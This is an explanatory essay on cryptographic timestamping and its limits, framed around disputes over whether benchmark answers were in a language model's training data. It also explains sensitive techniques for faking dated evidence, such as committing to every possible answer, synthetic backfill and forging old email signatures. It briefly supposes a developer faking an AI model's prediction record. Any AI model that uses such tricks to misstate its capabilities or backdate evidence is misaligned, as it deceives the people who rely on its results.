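# Proving when information existed in a world flooded with synthetic text

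## What would it take to prove when a text existed?

Dating a text means showing when it existed, in a way that convinces people who do not trust whoever presents it. An examiner can often tell the age of a paper document from the sheet itself and spot a later change. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, traced this to causality, since earlier events shape the paper and the paper leaves traces in later ones. A digital file has no lasting tie to any one medium. Anyone can copy it, alter a sentence and set the date field to 2009, and the copy will show no sign of the change. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, called for a way to date the data itself, whatever disk or tape holds it, with inventors' priority disputes and company records in mind. Language models have since made it possible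 to produce text of any apparent age at almost no cost. They have also given people a new reason to date text, because what a model could have learned depends on what existed when its developer trained it.

Suppose a research group writes a hard mathematics question, publishes it with its answer under the date 12 March 2026, and gives the question to a language model. The model's developer reports a cutoff of January 2026, meaning that the training data (the text from which the model learned) contains nothing later. The model answers correctly, and the group concludes that it worked the answer out, because the question was published after the cutoff. Then a critic objects that the answer was on a web forum in October 2025. These dates are realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026 for that model, so a question from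 March would have seemed safely new to anyone testing it that summer.

The critic is alleging contamination, which means that test questions, their answers or close variants were in what a model learned from or looked up. The critic may be right even if March and January are both correct, because October comes before January. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark paper, likewise warns, based on earlier studies, that recent publication does not by itself make a test set clean.

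The dispute runs together five claims that need different evidence:

1. The text existed by time *t*. (The critic: the answer existed by October.)
2. The text did not exist before *t*. (The group: nobody had written it before March.)
3. The text was publicly reachable by *t*.
4. The text was in the training data.
5. The text was not in the training data.

Some of these do support one another. For example, a page that anyone could load in October existed in October. The group's reasoning is also valid. If nobody had written the answer before March, it cannot be in data that the developer finished collecting in January. But the date on the group's web page is no evidence that nobody had written the answer earlier.

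### Existence by a given time

The easiest claim to prove is that a text existed by some time. The basic tool is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file by a public formula. Changing even a comma changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint or build a document to fit a given one. As Bayer and colleagues put it, "a hash value must follow its associated document in time." So if the hash of the forum answer appeared in a newspaper in October, the answer existed by then, even if the person who produces it now has a motive to lie. A timestamp is evidence, checkable by others, that a given hash existed no later than a stated time. Typically a service signs the hash together with the time, or someone places the hash in a public record copied so widely that nobody could rewrite it unnoticed.

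A hash matches only the exact bytes it was computed from. If the forum later corrects a typo in the post, the corrected post has a new hash and the old timestamp does not cover it. *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for timestamping all public content. In the discussion under it, the proposer accepts this limitation of hashes but answers that one can still produce the archived original, prove its date, and argue that the difference is irrelevant, which works as long as someone kept the original.

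Because a hash does not disclose the text, an author can also publish it as a commitment, then reveal the text later and let others check that it matches. Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues trace the idea to anagrams used by Galileo and Newton (*Timed Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*). If the text is short enough to guess, such as a one-number answer, the author adds a random string before hashing so that nobody can find the text by hashing every candidate. A critic who had committed to the answer in October could prove that it existed then. But the charge against the model depends on whether anybody else could have read the answer, which the commitment would not prove.

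A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check, so it shows who vouches for a statement. If the owner of the forum signs the sentence "this post dates from October", the signature proves that the owner vouches for the date, but the date is only as reliable as the owner's word. The proposer on the Effective Altruism Forum contrasts this with a timestamp in a public ledger, which doesn't require trusting the person who submitted the text. Timestamps from a single authority fall somewhere between the two because they are themselves signed statements about time, and *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) accordingly treats them as proof that relies on that authority.

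### Earlier non-existence

The critic needs only one good copy to prove that the answer existed in October, but the group would have to rule out every notebook, private drive, deleted post and chat log in the world to prove that it did not exist before March. No search covers all of these, so a search that finds nothing could have missed a copy.

A timestamp on the group's own question doesn't help either. It shows that the question existed by March, but the question could have been written ten years earlier. Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that any amount of time may pass between writing a document and stamping it. They concluded that a timestamp is in general only evidence against backdating, which means giving a text a date earlier than when it was made. People who promote timestamps sometimes blur this point. Starling Lab's *Timestamp Verification* presents a registered "proof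 of existence" as a way to establish the "first known creation" of a piece of media, but there may be earlier copies that were never registered.

Abadi and colleagues give an example in which the gap between signing a document and posting it costs somebody money. A bank wants to stop its customer Alice from writing cheques with future dates, so it requires her to post each signed cheque on a public ledger. Alice signs a cheque today with next month's date, gives it to a second bank as collateral for a loan, and posts it next month. The ledger entry is genuine and correctly dated, but it doesn't show when she signed the cheque.

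To prove that a text as a whole did not exist before time *t*, we can show that it contains something nobody could have predicted before *t*. Kidnappers rely on this when they photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) calls this the simple direction, since anyone can freely include headlines and stock prices, and says it is harder to prove that data existed before a certain time. Public random values allow more exact dating. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a service for this purpose. According to its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the service publishes a fresh random string of 512 bits about once a minute, signed and timestamped, and keeps every past value available.

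An unpredictable value dates only what it is firmly bound to. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list objected in *Best internet crypto clock* that uttering today's random value proves the utterance is recent, and asked why anyone would care. A hostage photograph works as proof because the newspaper and the living person are in the same picture. With plain text the binding is usually worthless, because anyone can paste this morning's headline at the top of an essay from 2015.

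### Bracketing a date

A lower and an upper bound together narrow down when a text was written. The lower bound is the earliest possible time, and the upper bound, which a timestamp supplies, is the latest. *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) calls them the past and future time brackets and explains them by the direction in which information travels. Information comes in from a place the distrusted party does not control for the past bracket, and goes out to such a place for the future bracket, as when an inventor mails a sealed envelope to get the postmark.

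The research group could have used this. Suppose the group announces a rule for turning a random string into the coefficients of an equation. At 10:00 on 12 March it applies the rule to the current beacon value, and at 10:05 it publishes the hash of the finished question. The coefficients come from a number that nobody knew before 10:00, and the hash was public at 10:05, so the group wrote the question in those five minutes.

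This holds only under three conditions. The group must announce the rule before the beacon value is published, because otherwise it could pick a rule that turns the value into an old question. The rule must allow many outcomes; if it allows only a thousand, somebody could have posted all thousand solutions in October. The beacon's operator must not have leaked the value early. Bennett thought this last weakness could not be removed from any single beacon, because outsiders can never be sure that the numbers are fresh. He proposed combining several independent beacons, so that only one operator needs to be honest.

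Even a perfect bracket dates only this equation with these coefficients. The method of solution may be a century old, and a worked example with other numbers may have been on the forum since October. A model that had learned from that example would have an advantage, and a beacon can't rule this out. So an author who plans ahead can prove that a particular string of characters didn't exist before a certain time, but can hardly ever prove the same about the idea it expresses.

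### Public reach and training data

Patent offices have long had to distinguish when a text existed from when it was published, because an invention is not new if the public could already read about it. In *Establishing the publication date*, the European Patent Office told its examiners to check first whether a given date is correct and then whether the content was available to the public on that date. For the forum post, a copy that an independent web archive captured in October would be useful evidence. The patent office counts a page as public even if it requires a password or payment, as long as readers have no duty to keep it confidential, but a program that collects web pages for training may never get past the login.

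Whether a text was publicly reachable does not settle whether a model was trained on it. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on public web material, open and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The October answer could therefore have been public but left out of the training data. It could also have been private and included through a purchased dataset, or it could have entered through the output of another model that had learned it.

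Searching the training data is the direct way to check whether it contained the answer, and one matching document settles that it did. Few people can do this because most developers of frontier models do not release the data. *Test of Time* (2025) gives this as the main obstacle to direct audits. The cutoff a developer reports is no substitute, because it gives only the latest date in the data. Even if the developer honestly reports a January cutoff, that does not show whether the data included a post from the previous October.

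Showing that a text is absent from training data is hard even for a developer that has all of the data. "Not in the training data" nearly always means that a particular search for particular strings found nothing. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one such search, by the developers of the open K2-Horizon models. They prepared items from 208 benchmarks and searched their training data for any matching 8-gram, a run of eight consecutive words or tokens. They then removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Matches were rare, at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data for which they had figures. The paper acknowledges that this method does not find paraphrased or translated items. That is a serious gap, because *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and derivative discussions as contamination,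 and lists blog posts and solution write-ups among the usual ways it enters training data.

Models that can search the web add another complication, because they can find test material during the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that this happens with recent benchmarks as well as old ones. In June, a model with a search tool could find the group's page from March even if the page wasn't in its training data.

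### Backdating in bulk

Everything so far would apply even if people still wrote all text themselves. Synthetic text has made less reliable a rule of thumb that courts, historians and patent examiners all used, which is that forging many old-looking documents that agree with each other is much harder than forging one. The European Patent Office applied a version of this rule to web pages in the April 2025 edition of its guidelines. It considered manipulation very unlikely given the internet's "sheer size and redundancy", and examiners could accept a page's date unless they had specific evidence against it. The European Patent Office (2026) replaced that edition on 1 April 2026.

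A U.S. evidence rule admitted statements in authenticated documents at least 20 years old, on the theory that documents of a certain age are more trustworthy, as JD Supra's *‘Ancient’ Data (and Documents)* recounts. The U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* limited the rule to documents from before 1998, because otherwise it could let in "vast amounts of unreliable electronically stored information". The drafters recognized that a rule made for scarce paper records did not suit abundant electronic files. They were worried about unreliable records in general rather than forged ones, and they did not change the rules for authenticating old documents.

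The old rule worked because a forger who wanted forty consistent documents had to write all forty, in different voices and without contradictions. Many famous forgeries involved far fewer. In *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) recall the Zinoviev Letter, a single document that the Daily Mail published four days before the British election of 1924. They argue that old techniques like this become much harder to counter once near-perfect fakes are cheap. These fakes are now cheap. Anthropic's least expensive model costs from $0.50 per million tokens of output, or roughly 700,000 words. At that price, ten thousand forum posts of 200 words each would cost less than two dollars.

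Synthetic backfill is machine-written text that someone creates now and inserts into the record as if it were older. It undermines the rule because agreement between documents is evidence only when the documents are independent. Ten thousand posts from one program should count as one source, but a reader can't easily tell them from posts by ten thousand people. A skilled forger would also fit the backfill around true events. Horvitz (2022), in *On the Horizon*, described "synthetic histories", in which a propagandist inserts fabricated items between real events and dates each one to suit the story.

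Horvitz also described a tactic that requires no false date. Someone places many variants of a story in obscure corners of the web, waits to see how events turn out, then promotes the variant that fits and deletes the others. The same tactic works with timestamps. A person could commit to a hundred thousand candidate answers in October and reveal only the correct one in March. The timestamp would accurately show that the answer existed in October, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone knew then that it was correct.

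Suppose the critic produces forty forum posts with October dates, from different accounts, all discussing the answer. Twenty years ago, that would have been close to conclusive. Today it shows only that the posts exist now, since a rival of the developer could have generated them quickly. A hash of just one post, stored in October in a record the critic could not have altered since, would be stronger evidence than all forty posts. But hardly anyone timestamps forum posts, so the lack of a hash gives little reason to think the posts are fake.

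## How does a cryptographic timestamp work?

The crudest way to date the October forum post would have been to send it to a digital safe-deposit box, a service that notes the time it receives a document and keeps a copy. Haber and Stornetta started from this arrangement in 1991 and listed its faults. The service can read the document, long documents cost money to send and store, and the service may lose its copy or note the wrong time. These faults disappear if the author sends only the hash, and the service signs the hash together with the time and returns the signed statement. The author can then check the time at once, and the service has no copy to lose. But a dishonest service can still sign a false date if a customer pays it to.

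### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta's answer was to make every certificate depend on earlier ones. The service numbers its requests. When request n arrives at time tₙ, with the hash yₙ from client IDₙ, the service signs the certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where the linking information Lₙ comes from the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here H is a hash function. Because Lₙ contains a hash of Lₙ₋₁, which contains a hash of Lₙ₋₂, and so on, each certificate fixes the whole sequence of requests before it. When the next request comes in, the service also tells the client who made that request.

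Suppose the forum post's author submitted its hash on 14 October 2025, as request 5,000. Anyone who suspects that the author bribed the service can ask client 5,001 for the next certificate, which must contain the post's hash. They can then check with client 5,002, or client 4,999, and so on in either direction. The service could not fake this entry the following June, because client 5,001 would have held a certificate with a different hash since October. It also could not give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to contain requests that nobody has made yet.

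Haber and Stornetta could not rule out a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. A service could invent a thousand clients and issue consistent certificates to all of them, so the challenger has to reach at least one real client who is independent of the service and kept the certificate. One variant makes lost certificates less of a problem by linking each request to several earlier ones. The links alone place a document only between its neighbours in the sequence, which dates it to within minutes at a busy service and days at a quiet one.

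Their 1991 paper also describes a scheme with no central service. A public formula uses the document's hash to choose k random witnesses from a directory, and each of them signs the hash with the time. The author can't pick friendly witnesses, because different witnesses would require a different hash. If a fraction p of the people in the directory would lie, a forger must try about 1/pᵏ hashes to find one that selects only liars. When half would lie, using 60 witnesses means a forger needs about a billion billion attempts. Even when 90% would lie, about 400 witnesses give the same protection. The drawback is that the witnesses must be reachable when the author wants the timestamp.

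### Newspapers and Merkle trees

A fake chain becomes useless once a hash from the real one is published where everyone can see it. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places keep on microfilm. The company Surety has run a linked chain since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Photographs from 2018 show Haber with the chain's current hash circled in red in the New York Times. To rewrite entries older than that edition, a forger would have to replace the printed copies. Readers can therefore confirm that a hash came before a particular day's newspaper without trusting the company, though they still depend on its clock for the hour.

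An advertisement has room for one hash, but a busy service may receive millions. A Merkle tree combines them into one. With four files, A, B, C and D, the service hashes each file, then hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes those two results into a single top hash. It prints only the top hash. The owner of C keeps the file, the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and a note of the order in which they are combined, since the order affects the result. With these, anyone can check that C was included without seeing A, B or D. They hash C, combine the result with the hash of D, combine that with the hash for A and B, and compare the outcome with the hash in the newspaper.

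Each doubling of the number of files adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A billion files need 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Hashes are commonly 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 960 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of text. A trillion files would need 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. With a simple linked list, a challenger might have to check a billion certificates to get from one file to the printed hash.

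A tree does not by itself show the order its files arrived in, so Bayer and colleagues preferred linear linking for a laboratory notebook, where the exact sequence of entries matters. They suggested combining the methods by having a company link its own records in order and send the latest hash to a shared service, which puts it in a tree with everyone else's.

### An authority that signs the time

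*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which engineers usually call RFC 3161, sets out a simpler design that requires users to trust the timestamping authority. A client sends the authority the hash of a file, often with a random number that the reply must repeat, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as new. The authority checks the hash's length but must not examine it further. It returns a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and an identifier for the policy it follows, all signed with a key that it uses only for this purpose.

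This design gives the most precise dates. A token may include its accuracy, so a time of 10:00:00 with an accuracy of one second means the authority made the token between 09:59:59 and 10:00:01. Without a guarantee about order, two tokens prove which came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

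However, a forger needs only the authority's cooperation or its key. Someone who steals the key in June can sign a token dated the previous October, and its signature will look the same as a real one. Adams and colleagues warn that after a theft, nobody can trust any token signed with that key, so honest customers lose their evidence too. They offer two remedies. The authority can keep an audit trail of every token it makes, which may separate the real ones from the backdated ones. Or the customer can also get a token from a second authority, so that a forger would have to compromise both. Keys also weaken with age, so under the standard, users should have old tokens stamped again.

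### Anchoring in a public ledger

OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, replaces the authority with the Bitcoin ledger. Placing a hash in a public record of this kind is called anchoring. About every ten minutes, a computer operator called a miner adds a block of transactions to the ledger. The miner must first find a number that makes the block's hash fall below a set target, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Each block has an 80-byte header that includes a time, the hash of the previous header and the top hash of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions. Each header therefore fixes the contents of its block's transactions and all earlier headers.

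A timestamp takes four steps:

1. The user's software hashes the file, appends a random string, hashes the result and sends it to a public server.
2. The server combines everything that arrives within one second into a Merkle tree and passes the top hash to a calendar, a public store of timestamps.
3. The calendar's operator combines many of these top hashes in a further tree and puts its top hash into a Bitcoin transaction.
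4. Some hours later, the user downloads the hashes that lead from the file to the block header and saves them as the proof.

Anyone with a copy of the block headers can repeat the hashing and check the result. Todd gives the example of 10,000 files, which would need 10,000 transactions if a user anchored each one separately but only one with a tree. This makes very large jobs practical, and Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports one of 750 million files. Redaelli (2025), in *Timestamping with OpenTimestamps*, lists ProofMode, a tool for verifying smartphone photos and videos, among the current users.

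Users don't have to trust the servers about dates. The worst a server's operator can do is go offline or lose data before the user has saved the complete proof, and the software uses two calendar servers by default to reduce this risk. Users do have to trust that no group of miners can outwork all the others. To insert the forum post into a block from 14 October 2025, a forger would have to redo the work for that block and every later one. By 15 June 2026, that would be about 35,000 blocks, and the other miners would keep adding more.

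The time in the header is much less exact than an authority's. According to *Block Chain*, part of Bitcoin's developer documentation, a block's time must be later than the median time of the previous 11 blocks and no more than two hours ahead of the clock of the computer checking it. Computers running Bitcoin Core, a widely used program for checking blocks, used to adjust their clocks to those of their peers, but since version 27.0 they have relied on their own.

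For proving that a text existed by a certain date, a block time that is too early is a much more serious error than one that is too late, because it backdates everything in the block, while a late time only makes the proof weaker than it could have been. Only the median rule guards against early times. The median of the previous 11 block times is normally about an hour old, so any miner who finds a single block can date it about an hour early.

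Backdating further requires controlling the median itself. Lopp calculates in *Bitcoin Timestamp Security* that a miner would need six of 11 blocks to move it noticeably. A miner with 1% of all mining power has about a one in two billion chance of getting them in any given run of 11. Mining six blocks in a row would let a miner date the last one about two hours early, or more if the blocks had come slowly. Such a run would take about two decades for a miner with 10% of the power, a week or two with 30%, and less than a day with 50%.

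If most miners cooperated, the rules would set no useful limit on backdating. In the discussion of Neiman's question *How accurate are the Bitcoin timestamps?* (2018), one developer described how a majority could let the ledger's clock advance one week for every two real weeks. Neiman argued that even selfish miners have a reason not to steal from the ledger, since theft would lower the value of their bitcoins, but that small lies about time would cost them nothing and might go unnoticed. The rules can't easily be tightened, because a computer that receives a block with an old time can't distinguish a falsely dated block from a real old one that arrived late.

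Todd estimates that the time is very likely right to within two or three hours, even if a sizable minority of miners cheat, and almost certainly right to within a day. That is precise enough to settle whether an answer existed in October or only in January, but two inventors who filed on the same morning would need tokens from an authority. Anyone who wants both precision and protection against a corrupt authority can get a token and then anchor it in Bitcoin. The calendar servers can't replace the token, because they are deliberately designed not to provide a verifiable time. Todd made this point in Neiman's thread after another developer suggested that an honest calendar server gives a more precise time.

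Block hashes can also serve as a random beacon like the one NIST runs. A miner who dislikes a hash can throw the block away, but gives up the reward for it. In a signed 2013 email to the Bitcoin Development mailing list, a contributor quoted a recent block and then pointed out that this dated only the signature, not the text.

The forum post *timestamping through the Singularity*, about protecting books and papers from being rewritten by a future AI, points out that this kind of timestamp also depends on someone preserving the original data and the proofs, as well as the ledger. One commenter objected that an AI able to rewrite all physical evidence could also rewrite every copy of the ledger. Another replied that a false history would still take as much computation to produce as the real one. The reply is persuasive against a forger with ordinary means, but the objection concerns an opponent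 who controls every computer on which anyone could check the ledger.

### Transparency logs and witnesses

A transparency log gives a quicker check by letting outsiders watch a service continuously. It is a public list whose operator may add entries but may never change or remove them. The best-known examples are the Certificate Transparency logs, which record the certificates browsers use to verify websites. The operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the top hash and the time.

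Users can ask the operator for two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof is the short list of hashes already described, and shows that an entry is in the tree. A consistency proof shows that yesterday's tree is the beginning of today's, and it also needs only a few dozen hashes for a log with a billion entries. If the operator deleted an entry from October or inserted a new one beside it, it could not produce a consistency proof between the tree head it signed in October and the current one.

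An operator could keep two lists and show one to a court and the other to everybody else. Both would pass every consistency test, because each would be consistent with its own past. To guard against this, independent organisations act as witnesses. Each witness stores the last tree head it approved and signs the next one only if a valid consistency proof links the two. Users reject any tree head that too few witnesses have signed.

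Suppose there are seven witnesses and users require five signatures. Two conflicting tree heads would need ten signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An operator who wants to show different histories to different people therefore has to corrupt three witnesses. An honest operator can carry on with two witnesses offline.

Witnesses who check only a log's consistency do not verify the operator's clock. If they also record when they sign, their signatures establish the latest time an entry could have been added, independently of the operator. More frequent signing makes that time more precise. A log whose witnesses sign every minute could date the forum post far more precisely than Bitcoin could. The forger would have to get the entry into the log in October or corrupt enough witnesses to replace the log's whole history since then.

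### What a timestamp leaves open

A sample proof in Todd's announcement shows that the text "Hello World!" existed by 28 May 2015. The proof is valid, although programmers had been using the phrase for decades. It doesn't show that the person who stamped the phrase wrote it or that the phrase was new.

A timestamp doesn't show who wrote a text, and RFC 3161 even forbids the authority to identify the requester in the token. A thief who copies an unpublished manuscript can timestamp it before the writer does. If someone signs a text and then timestamps the signature, the timestamp shows that the key holder had signed the text by then, but the key holder may have copied it. A timestamped statement can also be false. As Todd says of art records, a timestamped gallery receipt may be false, although the timestamp rules out someone having invented it after a dispute began.

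Narrowing the time in which someone could have tampered with a document can be very useful. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that stamps all its documents every day. If some turn out to be incriminating years later, it is too late to change them. They call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Similarly, a forger would have had to tamper with a saved web page before it was stamped, probably before anyone expected a lawsuit.

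The argument fails against somebody who plans ahead. Todd discusses the suspicion that the creators of ByteCoin, a cryptocurrency, had recently invented both the currency and its supposedly two-year-old community. He notes that timestamps from two years earlier would not settle this, since the creators could have stamped material during development without showing it to the public. Likewise, a person preparing synthetic backfill in 2026 can give it a genuine timestamp now, and in 2030 it will be provably four years old even if nobody read it in 2026.

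### Committing to every answer

Someone gains more by waiting if they can stamp many versions and later show only one. Todd gives the example of chat logs, where a person who expected a dispute over whether a colleague had said X or Y could have stamped two conflicting logs in advance. With more versions, a person can seem to have predicted events remarkably well.

Ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. To fake a prediction, someone can write out all 1,024, add a random string to each, and hash them, which produces 32 kilobytes of hashes. They put the hashes in one Merkle tree and anchor the top hash in January. In December, when the answers are known, they reveal only the correct list, its random string, and the ten hashes (320 bytes) that link it to the anchor.

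A reader can verify that the list existed in January and that all ten answers are right. Somebody guessing by coin flips would have had a one in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, but the prophet was certain to succeed. With 20 questions, there would be 1,048,576 combinations of answers, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds, and the proof would be only ten hashes longer.

The reader also has no way to find the 1,023 wrong lists. Their hashes keep them private and look like random numbers. Sharing a tree makes timestamps cheap, but it mixes hashes from many strangers, so the size of the tree does not show how many came from one person. A developer who wants to show that its AI model predicted ten experimental results could have stamped a thousand sets of predictions in the same way.

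The usual remedy is a public count of commitments tied to one identity. If a forecaster has committed to m different lists, the chance that one of them is right by luck is m/1,024. That is 0.1% for one list, nearly 10% for 100 lists, and 100% for all 1,024. If the count is complete, the reader can discount the success accordingly. Someone with a thousand free accounts could defeat the count by putting one list under each, so the identity has to be hard to duplicate, such as a registered company or a researcher's long-established public key.

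A forecaster can also promise to reveal every commitment by a fixed date and accept that readers will count any unopened one as wrong. Or the forecaster can publish the questions, hide only the answers, and agree beforehand with an independent party that only one commitment will count. Haber and Stornetta's company could stamp a daily log of all its documents, which would show whether any had since disappeared. Each of these measures has to be in place before the outcome is known, because nobody can later count the commitments a stranger made anonymously.

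### A ledger of undisclosed software flaws

Anthropic (2026) uses commitments for security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Publishing a flaw before the software's maintainers have fixed it would help attackers, so the company first publishes only a commitment date and a hash of the flaw's details. It computes the hash with SHA-3-512, a standard hash function with a 64-byte output. Once it has reported the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the status, severity and date of discovery. It reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the period for keeping the details private has ended. On 2 November 2026 its ledger had 7,349 entries, each for one finding.

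The hash covers a file in a fixed format, which includes the title, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the code that demonstrates it. To check a published finding, a reader downloads this file, computes its hash and compares the result with the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies even the order of the fields and the absence of spaces between them, because any difference would change the hash.

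The ledger also shows publicly how many entries Anthropic has made. Anthropic says that it never removes a hash and that withdrawn and duplicate entries stay visible. If it had filled the ledger with thousands of guesses and revealed only the correct ones, the rest would still be there, unrevealed or marked as withdrawn. But a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a failed guess, because editing the details of a finding produces a new hash and a new entry, and two entries can turn out to describe the same flaw.

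The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company says this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. For example, one hash in the ledger has a commitment date of 1 November, on a page that Anthropic last updated at 19:30 UTC on 2 November. The only evidence for the 1 November date is Anthropic's statement, but a reader who saved the page later on the evening of 2 November can prove to others that the hash existed by then, if the saved copy is in a record they trust.

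Suppose an outside researcher had published the same flaw on the morning of 2 November. The ledger's date would put Anthropic first, but the evening copy would not prove it, because someone could have written the file and computed its hash that afternoon. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since others first saw the hash, but not what the company's records contained before then.

Once outsiders see a hash, they can timestamp it to prove that it existed by then. All 7,349 hashes take up less than half a megabyte, and anyone could anchor a copy of the list in Bitcoin after each update. This would also let them check the promise that no hash ever disappears, which otherwise depends on somebody having kept an old copy. Any earlier commitment date would still depend on Anthropic's records, unless the company had anchored the hash or shown it to an independent witness on the day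 the hash was made.

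## How long does cryptographic evidence of a date last?

A signed timestamp can stop being evidence years after the authority issued it. Suppose an authority signed a token for the forum post on 14 October 2025, and in 2031 somebody works out how to compute the authority's secret key from its public one. That person can then sign a token for any text and date it to October 2025. The real token no longer proves when the post existed, just as if the key had been stolen, even if the authority guarded its key well.

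A hash in a newspaper or the Bitcoin ledger does not rely on a secret key for protection. Too many people hold copies of the record for a forger to change them all, so the forger would have to find a new text whose hash is already in the record.

### Collisions and second preimages

A collision is any pair of files with the same hash, where the attacker may choose both. A second preimage is a new file that matches the hash of one particular existing file, which is far harder to find. Similarly, a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday, but it takes 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. For a hash of n bits, trying files at random takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts to find a collision and about 2ⁿ to find a second preimage.

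SHA-1, once the standard hash function, produces 160-bit hashes, so brute force would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts to find any two files with the same hash, and about 2¹⁶⁰ to find a second file that matches the hash of a given one (a second preimage). In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI used a shortcut to produce two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash after about 2⁶³ computations. Nobody has published a second preimage for SHA-1. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude had improved attacks on SHA-1 by a factor of less than ten. Even a tenfold improvement in finding second preimages would still require more than 2¹⁵⁶ attempts.

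A collision like the one from 2017 does not let an attacker backdate a file, because the attacker builds both files together and both exist by the time the hash enters the record. But the hash no longer commits its publisher to a single file. A forecaster could prepare two predictions with the same hash, publish that hash, and later reveal whichever prediction came true, and anyone counting the forecaster's public commitments would see only one.

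A second preimage would allow real backdating, because a forger could write a text in 2031 and adjust it to match a hash from 2015. A large record makes this somewhat easier, since matching any one of a billion hashes takes about 2³⁰ times less work than matching a specific one. With a 256-bit hash, that still leaves about 2²²⁶ attempts.

In *Why I Timestamped My Journal*, Johnson describes timestamping an online journal again because the first timestamp relied on SHA-1. This was a sensible precaution, but the old timestamp had not failed. At worst, a sceptic could suspect Johnson of preparing two versions of an entry, but both would be as old as the timestamp.

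### Old email signatures

Signed email is an example of evidence that can weaken gradually. Under DKIM, a mail provider signs outgoing messages with a secret key and publishes the matching public key, so the receiving server can detect forged mail. The signature normally covers the text, the sender and the date line. It is only needed until the message arrives, but people keep their mail, and journalists have used the signatures to check leaked emails years later.

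Suppose the author of the forum post also emailed the answer to a friend on 14 October 2025, through a provider with a 1,024-bit RSA key. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can compute the secret key. The longest number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored has 896 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher did it in September with Claude's help. It took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, meaning 30 years of work for one graphics chip, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

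By the standard formula for how this work grows, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $16 million. Hardly anyone would pay this to win an argument about a benchmark, but a government might pay it to forge a diplomat's email. A 2,048-bit number would take more than 30 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one.

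The friend's email therefore becomes less convincing as factoring gets easier, even though nobody has altered it. Once someone has the key, they can forge any number of messages from that provider's users. The provider could also deliberately destroy the email's value as evidence by publishing the key. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green urged Google to publish its old DKIM secret keys, so that thieves could no longer prove that stolen emails were genuine. If the friend had anchored the complete email in October 2025, it would remain convincing, because the anchor would show that the signature existed before anybody else could have made it.

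### The findings of late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found while working with cryptographers. One reduces the computation needed to forge a signature without learning the secret key. An earlier forgery of this kind took 1,380 core-years (years of work for one processor core), according to the security writer Schneier (2026). It worked only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that signing software generally adds. DeepMind's agents cut the same calculation to 391 core-years, according to 凤凰网's *AI留给密码学的时间不多了* (2026), a Chinese news article.

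This has little bearing on old email. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that one forgery takes four billion requests. A provider that has deleted a retired key can't answer any of them.

The other weakness matters more for old email, because factoring reveals the secret key even if the provider retired it long ago. DeepMind considered an attacker who wants to factor many keys of the same length. 凤凰网 reports that after a large initial calculation, each further 1,024-bit key would take about a thirtieth of the work that earlier methods of this type required. This could greatly help someone who wants to forge old mail from thousands of companies, though it is of little use for obtaining a single provider's key. Neither weakness threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys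 Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two NIST standards meant to withstand quantum computers. A timestamping authority could sign tokens with one of these, the signature standard ML-DSA. The other, ML-KEM, is for agreeing on encryption keys and has no direct role in dating. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that would in theory beat earlier ones, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses.

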